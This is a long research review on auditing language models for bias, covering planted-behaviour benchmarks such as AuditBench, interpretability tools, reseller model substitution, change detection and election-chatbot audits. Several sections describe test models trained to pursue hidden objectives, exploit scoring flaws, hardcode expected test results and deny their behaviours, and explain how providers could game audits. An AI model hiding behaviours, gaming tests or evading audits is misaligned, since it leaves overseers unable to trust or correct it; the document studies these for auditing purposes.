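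*Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) supports this explanation. It found that three open models spread cues to race over many internal units, which also responded to geography, language and culture. Reversing selected units changed some biased predictions but left substantial bias. Tripathy and Buckmann, using autoencoders, found no race feature in the mortgage model, although its average activations differed by race. An auditor who finds no such feature therefore can't conclude that the model ignores race.

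An auditor can also examine how the model represents the quality that a decision is supposed to depend on. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identified a direction for expertise and compared candidates' scores along it by race and gender. Steering along that direction noticeably changed hiring rates. The comparison uses scores read from ordinary résumés without steering, so it avoids the problem of artificial activations, but the direction may still represent more than expertise.

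All these internal experiments used open models with at most 27 billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial systems are thought to be. Karvonen and Marks could measure the hiring gaps in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini from outside, but without the weights they could not test whether removing a direction would close them. None of these studies had a known correct answer to check its results against, which researchers have when they plant a bias themselves.

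## How often do auditors find a bias that was planted?

In AuditBench, a set of test models with planted behaviours, an AI agent that could only chat with a model found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. With the best additional tool, it succeeded in 58.0%. Success depends heavily on how researchers planted the behaviour and on how much the auditor knew beforehand. Many planted biases are far larger than those measured in ordinary models, so these rates probably don't apply to a hiring gap of two or three points.

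### Why researchers plant biases

An auditor who finds no bias in an ordinary model can't tell whether the model has none or the audit missed one. Researchers therefore train a known bias into a test model, often called a model organism, and count how often auditors who haven't been told what the bias is find it.

Marks and colleagues ran an early contest of this kind in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers, and had four teams of people investigate it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found the objective. Four attempts are too few to estimate a reliable success rate, since three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. The contest also can't be repeated with the same people, because they now know the answer. Later studies have mostly replaced the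 teams with AI agents, which can start afresh as often as needed.

### 56 models with a hidden behaviour

Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 hidden behaviours in each copy of Llama 3.3 70B. Some of the behaviours are biases, meaning that a feature of the input shifts the answer. One model gives only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic, and another leans towards Russia's interests when it discusses policy. Others are general habits, such as flattery.

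The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, with example conversations or with 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which produced 56 models in total.

The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model counted the attempt as a success if any guess was right. The agent made 16 attempts per model with each set of tools, or 896 attempts per set.

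| Tools available in addition to chat | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Three prompting techniques, used by the agent alone | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same techniques, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Conversations recorded by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools needed only black-box access. Tools that read or changed the model's activations helped most with document-trained models that had received the weaker training against confessing. They raised the success rate for those models from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. With the stronger training, the agent did 3 to 4 percentage points worse with these tools than with chat alone.

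Allowing ten guesses makes the task easier than a real audit. An agent can succeed when only one of its guesses matches the planted behaviour, but a bank that received such a list about its own model would have to test all ten. Some of the other guesses may also be true, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove quirks that Llama already had. Every test model had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an agent would report one in a model that had none.

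The way a behaviour was planted mattered as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The easiest group had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, while the hardest had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of attempts on the easiest group. On the hardest, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve made the agent less successful than plain chat did.

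### Why useful evidence often did not help

Agents often failed to use a good tool. In two-thirds of the attempts that offered a tool for having the model continue a piece of text, the agent never used it. The version with a helper model did much better because it wrote the prompts and ran them automatically.

Other tools distracted the agent. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often as it did without them, and in half of those attempts it tested ideas taken from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Petri helped the agent find one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 attempts instead of 17. But the agent found another behaviour, protecting animals by withholding information, in only 37 of 64 attempts instead of 60. Steering the models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they did not have, and the agent followed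 these false leads.

Relevant evidence did not always lead the auditing agent to the right guess. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its program. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was close to the answer, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for this kind of cheating.

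The tools worked best when their output gave the agent something specific to test. Chat alone rarely revealed that one model praised Anthropic staff, and none of the tools for examining activations helped. One black-box tool had the model write messages as if it were the user, and some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff of different AI companies, and found the bias in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another. A paired test could have exposed this bias with a few questions, but only if the auditor had thought to vary the user's employer.

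### What inside access can add

An auditor may not need to look inside a model that explains its decisions truthfully when asked. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Pando* by training 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, to follow hidden yes-or-no rules about cars, films or safety policy. Each input had ten named fields, and each rule used one to four of them. For example, one rule was to recommend buying any car from 2010 or earlier.

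A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation based on unrelated fields, and a third were not trained to explain themselves. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's decisions on 90 other inputs.

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what inside evidence can add. Let A be the best possible share of correct predictions given the observed decisions and the model's explanation, and A′ the best possible share when the auditor also has evidence from inside the model. Then

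**0 ≤ A′ − A ≤ √(I / 2),**

where I is the extra information that the inside evidence gives about the model's next answer. It is measured in nats, a unit in which a fair coin toss carries 0.69.

The limit holds because new evidence improves a prediction only by changing the probability the auditor assigns to "yes". The gain in accuracy can't exceed the average size of that change, which Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits to √(I/2). Suppose an auditor starts with an even chance of "yes" or "no", and the inside evidence always makes one answer 60% likely. The extra information, I, is 0.0201 nats, so the limit is √0.01007, or 10.03 percentage points. The actual gain, from 50% to 60%, is 10 points, just under the limit.

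If a truthful explanation states the whole rule, I is zero and inside evidence can't improve the best possible prediction. A tool may still help a real auditor by drawing attention to something they overlooked. The table shows the share of correct predictions.

| Evidence in addition to ten decisions | No explanation trained | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
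| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the model's explanation was missing or false, gradients and a related method, relevance patching, raised accuracy by about 3 to 5 points. Gradients measure how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each part of the input. The other methods that look inside the model made little difference or did slightly worse than using no tool. When the model's explanation was truthful, asking for it worked better than any of these methods.

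Relevance patching improved the agent's predictions, but it helped more with the most important question in a bias audit, which is whether a field affects the decision at all. For models with no training in explaining themselves, it raised the agent's score for naming the right fields from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100. Predictions improved less because the agent also had to work out the exact thresholds, such as the year 2010.

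Zhong and colleagues then examined what each method was measuring. In the car task, whether a field belonged to the hidden rule accounted for 55.5% of the variation in relevance patching scores. It accounted for only 2.3% of the variation in scores from the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words, while 46.8% depended on which field it was. The logit lens mostly showed what the model was reading rather than what it used to decide, so an auditor who sees words about race in its output can't conclude that race affected the answer.

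The agents could not choose their own questions, which may make methods that examine the model's internals look more useful than they would be in practice. An auditor who can choose questions can change one field at a time and often find out directly which fields affect the model's answer.

### Race, gender and age biases in medical models

The study closest to a real bias audit is *How to Train Your Model Organism*, by Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026). They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to answer multiple-choice medical questions with one of three biases: lower doses for Asian patients, a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, or aggressive treatment for young patients. The training worked well enough for them to use 163 versions: 61 with the race bias, 59 with the gender bias and 43 with the age bias.

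An auditing agent was told that the model might be biased, but not how. It started with ten of the model's answers, three of which responded to questions containing the planted feature, and could then write its own test cases. A judge scored how well its conclusion matched the true bias on a scale from 1 to 5. The agent identified the race bias best and the age bias worst.

The training had taught the models only which option to choose, so any reasoning they wrote reflected habits from the original model. When they gave a biased answer, the reasoning cited the patient's race in 79% of cases for the race bias, gender in 44% for the gender bias and age in only 9% for the age bias. Across all 163 models, the agent did better with black-box access when a model cited its bias more often (correlation of 0.79).

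This is good evidence that auditors more often miss biases that models don't mention. However, the correlation pools three very different biases, so part of it may come from other differences between them. A doctor can have good reasons to treat a young patient more aggressively, which could make the age bias look like ordinary medicine. A more persistent auditor might also have found more, since the agent used an average of only 3.4 of its 15 permitted turns in the black-box audits, even though its instructions encouraged it to use most of them.

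Tools that read or alter the model's internals helped with the race bias but not reliably with the others. In one audit of the race bias, the readout from a method similar to the logit lens included "Asians", "dosage" and "minimal", and the agent's score rose from 3.44 to 4.44. In an audit of an age bias, steering towards honesty made the model mention lithium, a drug that was not in the case. The agent spent one attempt investigating lithium and never tested the patient's age. Its score fell from 3.11 to 1.00, the lowest possible.

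### When training damages the test model

Planting a behaviour can damage the rest of the model, which can distort a comparison of audit methods. Wang and colleagues examined 80 of the Pando models that had learned to answer only yes or no, and found that the models' general chat quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's. On mathematics problems, a judge could tell their written reasoning from the original model's about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

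Wang and colleagues retrained all 80 models to follow the same hidden rules, using a different method, which teaches a model to prefer one answer to another. The new models still followed their rules at least 95% of the time and were otherwise much closer to the original. The logit lens tended to become more useful where retraining restored more of a model's general knowledge and chat quality, so Pando's poor result for it may be partly due to damaged models. Most of the other tools showed no such link.

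Repairing a model does not always make its bias easier to see. Among the medical models with a race bias, those with better medical accuracy had more information about the bias in their reasoning and in one readout of their internals. Among those with a gender bias, models with better chat quality had less information about the bias in that readout. These are correlations, so they do not establish that damage to the models changed the audit results.

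The training recipe can determine whether a method that examines a model's internals succeeds, even when training does no obvious damage. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in two small open models. They used several training methods, adjusted so that each quirk appeared about equally often under every method. They then tested activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words.

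Using these descriptions, an investigator identified the quirk in 41.1% of tests on models trained directly. The rate was 16.3% for models that had learned the same quirks by imitating one of those models, and 10.8% when the researchers built the quirk into the model's normal post-training, which is closer to how a real bias might arise. A high detection rate on one set of test models may therefore depend more on how their makers trained them than on the audit method.

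### Measuring a suspected bias is easier than finding an unknown one

These results are compatible with the steering audit of credit decisions, which exposed a gender bias that a simple text test had missed. Those auditors had chosen beforehand to test for gender bias. In AuditBench, the steering vectors represented honesty or a readiness to confess, and the agent still had to work out what the hidden behavior was.

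An auditor's prior knowledge can also make black-box methods look very effective. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to tailor its advice to women or men while denying that it knew the user's gender. The best black-box methods revealed the gender more than 90% of the time, and methods that examined the model's internals also helped, though less. But the auditor already knew that the secret was the user's gender and had only two answers to choose from, so guessing would have succeeded half the time.

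Pando's agents had an intermediate amount of information, since they knew the ten fields that might matter. The automated search by Arcuschin and colleagues also used a prepared list of features to test for planted biases. An auditor with such a list can check every item and correct for the number of tests, while an auditor without one has to think of the right feature first.

Auditors can make a hidden bias easier to find by exaggerating whatever is unusual about a model. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for owls or for the soft drink Fanta in a small Llama model. They chose a stage of training when the preference appeared in answers about animals or drinks but hardly ever in other conversations. They then attached a small add-on to the original Llama and trained the add-on to imitate the biased model on unrelated questions. The add-on was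 too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it mainly learned the most consistent one, which was the hidden preference. With the add-on, the original Llama brought up owls or Fanta much more often than the biased model did.

| Planted preference | Auditing agent | Found in the suspect model | Found in the exaggerated copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owls | Petri | 37% | 70% |
| Owls | AuditBench agent | 13% | 30% |
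| Fanta | Petri | 33% | 100% |
| Fanta | AuditBench agent | 17% | 67% |

Each figure comes from 30 sessions. Repeating a weak audit raises the chance of finding a bias. If each session has a 33% chance of success and sessions are independent, there is a 98% chance that at least one of ten will succeed (1 − 0.67¹⁰). But each session can also produce a false suspicion, so Talaei and colleagues advise against relying on a single positive session when nobody knows what the bias is.

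The exaggeration method requires the model as it was before anyone planted the bias. A company that asks another firm to customise an open model has that earlier version, but an outsider testing ChatGPT or Claude does not. Similarly, Szablewski and colleagues found that their inside methods generally worked best when they could compare a model with its earlier version.

### How far planted biases resemble natural ones

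The most important difference between planted biases and those in ordinary models is size. To count as successfully trained, the medical models with a gender bias had to give the biased answer to at least 75% of the test questions about women and at most 5% of the same questions about men, a gap of at least 70 percentage points. For race and age, the minimum gap was 30 points. The hiring gaps in ordinary models are so much smaller that an agent that asks a few dozen questions has almost no chance of noticing one, even if it is good at finding planted biases.

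Planted and natural biases also differ in origin. Researchers usually plant a behaviour with a short round of narrow training at the end, which can leave clear traces in the activations. Cywiński and colleagues saw this in an early version of their study, where methods that examine a model's internals were unrealistically effective on one kind of model, so they added ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data. Natural biases can develop from millions of documents during pre-training and overlap with useful knowledge, which probably makes them harder to isolate.

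Narrow training can also make a model inconsistent. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* asked models 175 clear questions 20 times each and counted incompatible answers. Ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 positions per question. All the narrowly trained models were less consistent, including two trained to give economic answers with a left-wing or right-wing slant. Mixing harmless examples into the training data made the economic models about as consistent as the original model. A bias that appears at random is a poor substitute for a stable one, and researchers can't distinguish the two if they report only how often a bias appears.

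Planted behaviours can be harder to find than natural ones when the model has had extra training in denying them, as the AuditBench models had. An ordinary model with a hiring bias usually just leaves the bias out of its explanation. Detection rates also depend on the auditor, and a stronger agent than Claude Haiku 4.5 may well do better.

A few studies have tried the same method on both planted and natural behaviours. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, briefly train a copy of a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, letting only a small share of its weights change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden situation learns to show it everywhere faster than a model that does not. The auditor has to name the behaviour but does not need to know what triggers it.

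The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary Qwen model they were built on. It also worked on a natural fault in Qwen3.6-35B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. When only 5% of the trainable weights could change, the model reached 64% of the score it reached when all of them could. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search had never found in this model. Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit. A false claim about running code is also much easier to recognise in a single answer than a small preference for one group of applicants.

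## What can be established about a model that can only be queried?

An outsider who questions a model can prove that its answers to those questions are biased, but not that it is unbiased on other questions, that the public uses the same system, or that the system will behave the same way next month. Better statistics don't remove these limits. A provider that knows the test questions in advance can also make the model pass without removing the bias.

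### Biases that appear on rare prompts

Suppose a bias appears only when a prompt contains some trigger, such as the name of a particular former employer, and the trigger occurs in a fraction f of prompts. The chance that n random prompts all miss it is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

**n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f) ≈ 3 / f.**

For a trigger that occurs once in 1,000 prompts, an auditor needs about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the trigger combines two independent features, each found in one prompt in 100, the auditor needs about 30,000. The first trigger would appear about 1,000 times a day in a service that handles a million daily requests.

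Encountering a trigger once is also not enough to recognise it, because one odd answer among 3,000 looks like noise. Averages don't help much either, because even if the trigger always turned a yes into a no for one group, the gap across all applications would be only 0.1 percentage points. Detecting a gap that small would take about 455,000 pairs if 5.8% of them were discordant, as in the GPT-3.5-turbo hiring test.

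Targeted search helps by making the trigger more common in the test than in ordinary use. Suppose an auditor suspects that former employers affect the output and writes prompts in which the trigger appears once in 20. About 60 prompts then give the same 95% chance of including the trigger at least once. An auditor who can name the trigger can put it in every pair and run an ordinary paired test.

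A targeted search that finds nothing is harder to interpret than a random one that finds nothing. If an auditor could recognise the bias on sight and saw none in the responses to 3,000 random prompts, the trigger probably occurs in fewer than one in 1,000 prompts of that kind. Testing 3,000 prompts about the wrong features doesn't establish such a limit. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box methods are unreliable for finding failures that typical test sets miss, and that white-box access makes the search more efficient.

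### Is the tested system the one people use?

A model's public name does not tell an auditor which system is answering. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out that a name refers to a service that combines weights, system prompts, search components, safety filters, settings and hardware. The company can change any of these and keep the name. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. The name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested the model days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

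Outsiders who test the chat product instead of the programming interface also test the product's system prompt and search tool, but a new account lacks the memory that a long-standing user's account has built up.

The model itself may also differ, because many customers reach it through another company, which can save money by serving a compressed version or a cheaper model. Model equality testing checks whether two services give the same distribution of answers. In *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), the auditor sends the same prompts several times to the suspect service and to a trusted reference. The reference can be a copy the auditor runs for an open-weight model, and is usually the developer's own interface for a closed one.

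The auditor then takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token. The distance between the services is

**D = average matches within the reference + average matches within the suspect − 2 × average matches between the two.**

Suppose that, on average, two answers from the reference match in 12 positions, two from the suspect match in 14, and one from each match in 10. Then D = 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. If both services ran the same model in the same way, the three averages would be about equal and D would be close to zero. To see whether chance could explain a D of 6, the auditor pools the answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates D, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give 6 or more, the auditor concludes that the services differ.

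With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected alterations such as weight compression about 77% of the time. In the summer of 2024, it detected differences from Meta's released weights in 11 of 31 commercial endpoints (addresses to which programs send requests) for Llama models. Each audit cost less than $1. But a difference does not mean that one service is more biased. The altered model may have the same hiring gap as the original, and a service that passes on general prompts may still treat job applications differently.

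### Resold and substituted models

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to commercial models, often in countries where the developers don't sell it. They found 17 of these services used in 187 academic papers. They then tested 24 endpoints at three popular services with a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers with those of known models.

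Eleven endpoints (46%) matched a model other than the one advertised. Two advertised as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. But not every mismatch is evidence of fraud. In seven cases the closest match came from the advertised model's developer, and one endpoint sold as GPT-5-mini matched the more expensive GPT-5. When the researchers knew which model was running, the fingerprint test wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions.

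An endpoint can also pass the fingerprint test but still behave very differently from the official service. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, but they answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own interface. A researcher who measured bias through one of these resellers could not safely attribute the result to Google's service.

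*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used obscure factual questions to which a model keeps giving the same answer, even a wrong one. On six resale platforms, 7 of 28 endpoints gave answers inconsistent with the official model's, two of them only narrowly. Six of the seven were advertised as Claude models.

These tests can also wrongly flag honest providers. When Fang and colleagues kept the model the same but changed settings such as the system prompt and temperature, model equality testing raised a false alarm in 29 of 30 trials. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a false-alarm rate of 67% with added system prompts, compared with 7% for its own test, which looks at the software tools a model chooses. Both teams were promoting a rival method, but their findings agree. Such an alarm may still be useful to a bias auditor, because an added system prompt can bias a genuine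 model's answers.

### Changes without notice

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. Every hour, the researchers sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the first token in the reply. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Almost all the changes affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply.

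Only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach returned probabilities. A second study, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needed only the text. It used prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most probable reply. At temperature zero, a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so a reply that used to vary becomes constant. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints showed a lasting change. Together AI's public log confirmed one of these changes, in which the provider had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion.

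Official version labels are little help. OpenAI's older interface returns a code that is supposed to identify the configuration behind each answer. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes for six model names between March and May 2026, using the same prompt each time. No code accounted for more than 18.8% of the answers under any name, even when the name included a fixed date. OpenAI doesn't explain exactly what the code covers, so many of the differences may come from hardware and have little effect on the answers. That would fit the earlier study, which found no changes at OpenAI's endpoints. Still, an auditor can't use the code to prove that a model is the one tested last month.

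Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, stress that a model's text alone cannot prove which component changed or whether anyone intended the change. Detecting a change also doesn't show whether a bias grew or shrank. To find out, an auditor can repeat the bias test whenever monitoring detects a change. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring that uses probabilities costs about $0.14 a year.

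### When only some requests reach a biased model

A provider may send some requests to one model and the rest to another. Suppose a share p goes at random to a biased model that approves two groups at rates a₁ and a₂, a gap of d. The other requests go to an unbiased model that approves both groups at rate b. The measured gap is

**[p·a₁ + (1 − p)·b] − [p·a₂ + (1 − p)·b] = p × d.**

If 10% of requests reach a model with a gap of 5 percentage points and the rest reach a model with no gap, the auditor measures a gap of half a point. At the rate of discordant pairs in the GPT-3.5-turbo hiring test, detecting half a point takes about 18,200 pairs, 100 times as many as detecting the full gap. Even more pairs may be needed, because the two halves of a pair go to different models 18% of the time, which adds noise if one model is stricter than the other.

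Dilution shrinks the average gap, but every applicant whose request reaches the biased model still faces the full 5 points. Accidental faults can also affect only some requests. According to Chauvin and colleagues, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If a fault created a 5-point gap in 16% of requests, an audit would measure an average gap of 0.8 points.

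The formula assumes that requests are routed at random. If the route depends on the account, region or time of day, an auditor with one account might measure the full gap or none of it. If the route depends on something linked to the group, such as language, two unbiased models can together produce a gap because one is stricter than the other.

Identity tests often miss a different model when it answers only a small share of requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, sent 200 requests to services that answered 10% of them with a different model. Two older tests, including model equality testing, never detected the substitution after the researchers adjusted them to tolerate honest differences in settings. The company's own test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases, but never in one case that involved an earlier version of the same model. That test also requires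 the advertised model's weights, so it can't check a closed model.

### When the provider knows the test

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, show how easily a provider can manipulate an audit it recognises. In an audit of 400 decisions, 200 for each group, changing one decision moves a group's approval rate by half a percentage point, so a provider can hide a one-point gap by changing two decisions.

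They also cite a case from outside language models. According to a 2025 Reuters report, Meta monitored the searches that Japanese regulators used to find fraudulent adverts. It then ran the same searches and deleted the adverts that came up, which made the problem look smaller than it was.

A larger audit reduces this problem but may not remove it. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, consider a company that passes an audit and then deploys a different model, which has to agree with the first only on the audited cases. Let N be the number of cases in which a changed decision would widen the gap, B the number of cases the auditor can check, and s the size of the larger group. The gap can then grow by at least

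**(N − B) / s, if N is larger than B.**

With 1,000 people in each group, 900 such cases and an audit of 300, the gap could still grow by 60 percentage points. This is a worst case, because it assumes the company wants the largest possible gap and can build a model to fit any set of answers. In the experiments, ordinary classifiers left less room for manipulation. But *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) concludes that a platform with a sufficiently flexible model can always game a black-box audit without losing much accuracy, and large language models are very flexible.

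These proofs show what a dishonest provider could do, but they are not evidence that AI companies cheat on bias tests. An honest developer can get a similar result by training a model on a published test, and a model may detect a test without its developer's help.

Auditors can protect themselves by keeping their questions secret and mixing in some whose ordinary answers they have already collected. If a provider alters a share r of its answers and cannot recognise the k check questions, the chance of catching at least one alteration is

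**1 − (1 − r)ᵏ.**

With 20 check questions, the chance of checking at least one altered answer is about 10% if the provider alters 2 answers in 400, and 64% if it alters 20. Godinot and colleagues therefore propose making the provider answer a much larger set of cases, while using encryption to hide which ones the auditor will count. The provider would then have to alter many more answers to be confident of passing. A regulator would need the power to impose this arrangement. With a language model, the auditor would also have to allow for answers that change by chance.

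### Would deeper access solve these problems?

Finding rare triggers is not the only reason for deeper access. Casper and colleagues note that a system can pass a simple discrimination test even when its underlying reasoning is biased, and that access to documents and training data would help auditors choose better tests.

Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the necessary minimum, and add that it carries fewer risks than deeper access and works for any kind of model. They leave open when an auditor needs more, so the two positions are compatible. Google went further in 2021, telling the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as testing inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

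Deeper access creates the risk of a leak, which could expose trade secrets or let others copy the model, and keeping that access secure takes staff and equipment. To limit the risk, Casper and colleagues suggest giving auditors an interface for analysing the weights without copying them, or having auditors work at a secure site. They also suggest legal safeguards modelled on those for audits in other industries.

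Access to a model's weights is not always the most useful kind of access for detecting bias. White-box tools gave mixed results in tests with planted biases, and several of the problems above call for information other than the weights.

| Question | Access that would help | What could remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Does a rare prompt trigger a bias? | Gradients, training data, samples of real requests | Triggers that nobody looked for |
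| Is this the product people use? | System prompts, search and memory settings | Differences between users |
| Has the system changed? | A log of changes, signed proof of the configuration | Whether the change affected a bias |
| Did the provider prepare for the test? | Records of real decisions | Decisions missing from the records |

Publishing a system prompt takes little effort but leaves out the instructions that other companies add. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a system in which secure hardware would sign each answer, so that an auditor could check which configuration produced it without seeing the weights. This requires the provider's cooperation and considerable engineering, and the auditor has to trust the provider to set up the hardware honestly.

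Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments in 2026 still rely on what is publicly available. Special arrangements for researchers have a poor record at social media companies. Godinot and colleagues list cases in which companies delayed or withheld promised data, supplied data with errors, or changed an algorithm during a study without notice. Some research interfaces also returned results that differed from what users saw.

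Ordinary access can also shrink. OpenAI's newer programming interface no longer returns the configuration code. In September 2025, the company began requiring replies of at least 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through the gateway OpenRouter. This blocked the one-token monitoring test on that route.

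## How do these biases affect news reporting done with AI?

AI tools can slant a news story through the sources they find, the attributions they leave out and the wording they suggest. Recent audits found many errors in chatbots' answers about news and elections, but most could not show whether those errors favour one political side. Slant is harder for an editor to catch than factual errors, because every sentence in a slanted article may be true.

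### Where a bias can enter a story

Suppose a newspaper covers a dispute over a new voting law and uses a language model at every step.

| Step | Task for the model | How a bias can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Finding sources | Search for pages about the law | The side that publishes more supplies most of the pages |
| Translating | Put an official's statement into English | Conditions drop out, or a loaded term becomes neutral |
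| Summarising | Shorten an interview | The speaker's opinion becomes a fact |
| Drafting | Write the opening paragraphs | The tone is more sceptical towards one party |
| Checking | Assess a claim the reporter believes | The model agrees with the reporter |
| Answering readers | Reply to questions on the newspaper's website | The answer depends on the reader's language or wording |

A bias at one step can pass unnoticed through the next. If a search returns eight pages from one side and two from the other, a summary that treats every page equally will reproduce the imbalance, and a fact-checker who compares the summary with those ten pages will find nothing wrong.

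Chatbots can go beyond reporting the news. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), the US broadcaster NPR tested five chatbots before the November elections, and four of them listed candidates to vote for when pushed.

### Errors and slant in the main audits

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, is one of the largest studies of AI assistants' answers to news questions. Journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries put 30 questto the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. They rated 2,709 answers from May and June 2025. In the BBC's ratings, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. Newer models have since replaced those versions, but the EBU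 still cited the study in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

Later audits focused on the US midterm elections of November 2026. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation and extremism, analysed 2,400 answers from six models about elections in ten states (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested whether seven chatbots cited partisan sites posing as local newspapers (reported in Novaknown, *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites*, 2026).

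The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) commissioned a much larger collection of more than 150,000 answers from seven AI services. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) summarises the results, which NPR reported in November. Forum AI, a company led by a former Meta executive, asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

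| Audit | Main result | Can it show political slant? |
|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | 45% of answers had a significant problem | No, the ratings did not record which side benefited |
| ISD | 29% of English answers about voting rules were incomplete, outdated or wrong, and 45% of Spanish ones | No, but it can show a bias by language |
| NewsGuard | 48.2% of 168 answers cited a partisan site | Only in the choice of sources |
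| IFPG | 13.9% of answers about voting rules were outdated or wrong | No, its hostile questions concerned only Democrats |
| Forum AI | 90% of election answers failed on accuracy, bias or sources | Not from this combined figure |

To tell whether a chatbot is slanted, an auditor has to record which side each mistake helps or ask matching questions about both sides, because the error rate alone doesn't show it. For example, a chatbot that makes 100 mistakes about two candidates has no overall lean if 50 help each one, but is slanted if 90 help the same one.

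In IFPG's audit, when questions repeated attacks on Democratic candidates, reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% to 4% of the chatbots' citations, and partisan outlets rose to 8.3%. A hostile question can therefore change which sources a reader sees. The audit had no matching attacks on Republicans, so it does not show whether the chatbots treated the parties differently.

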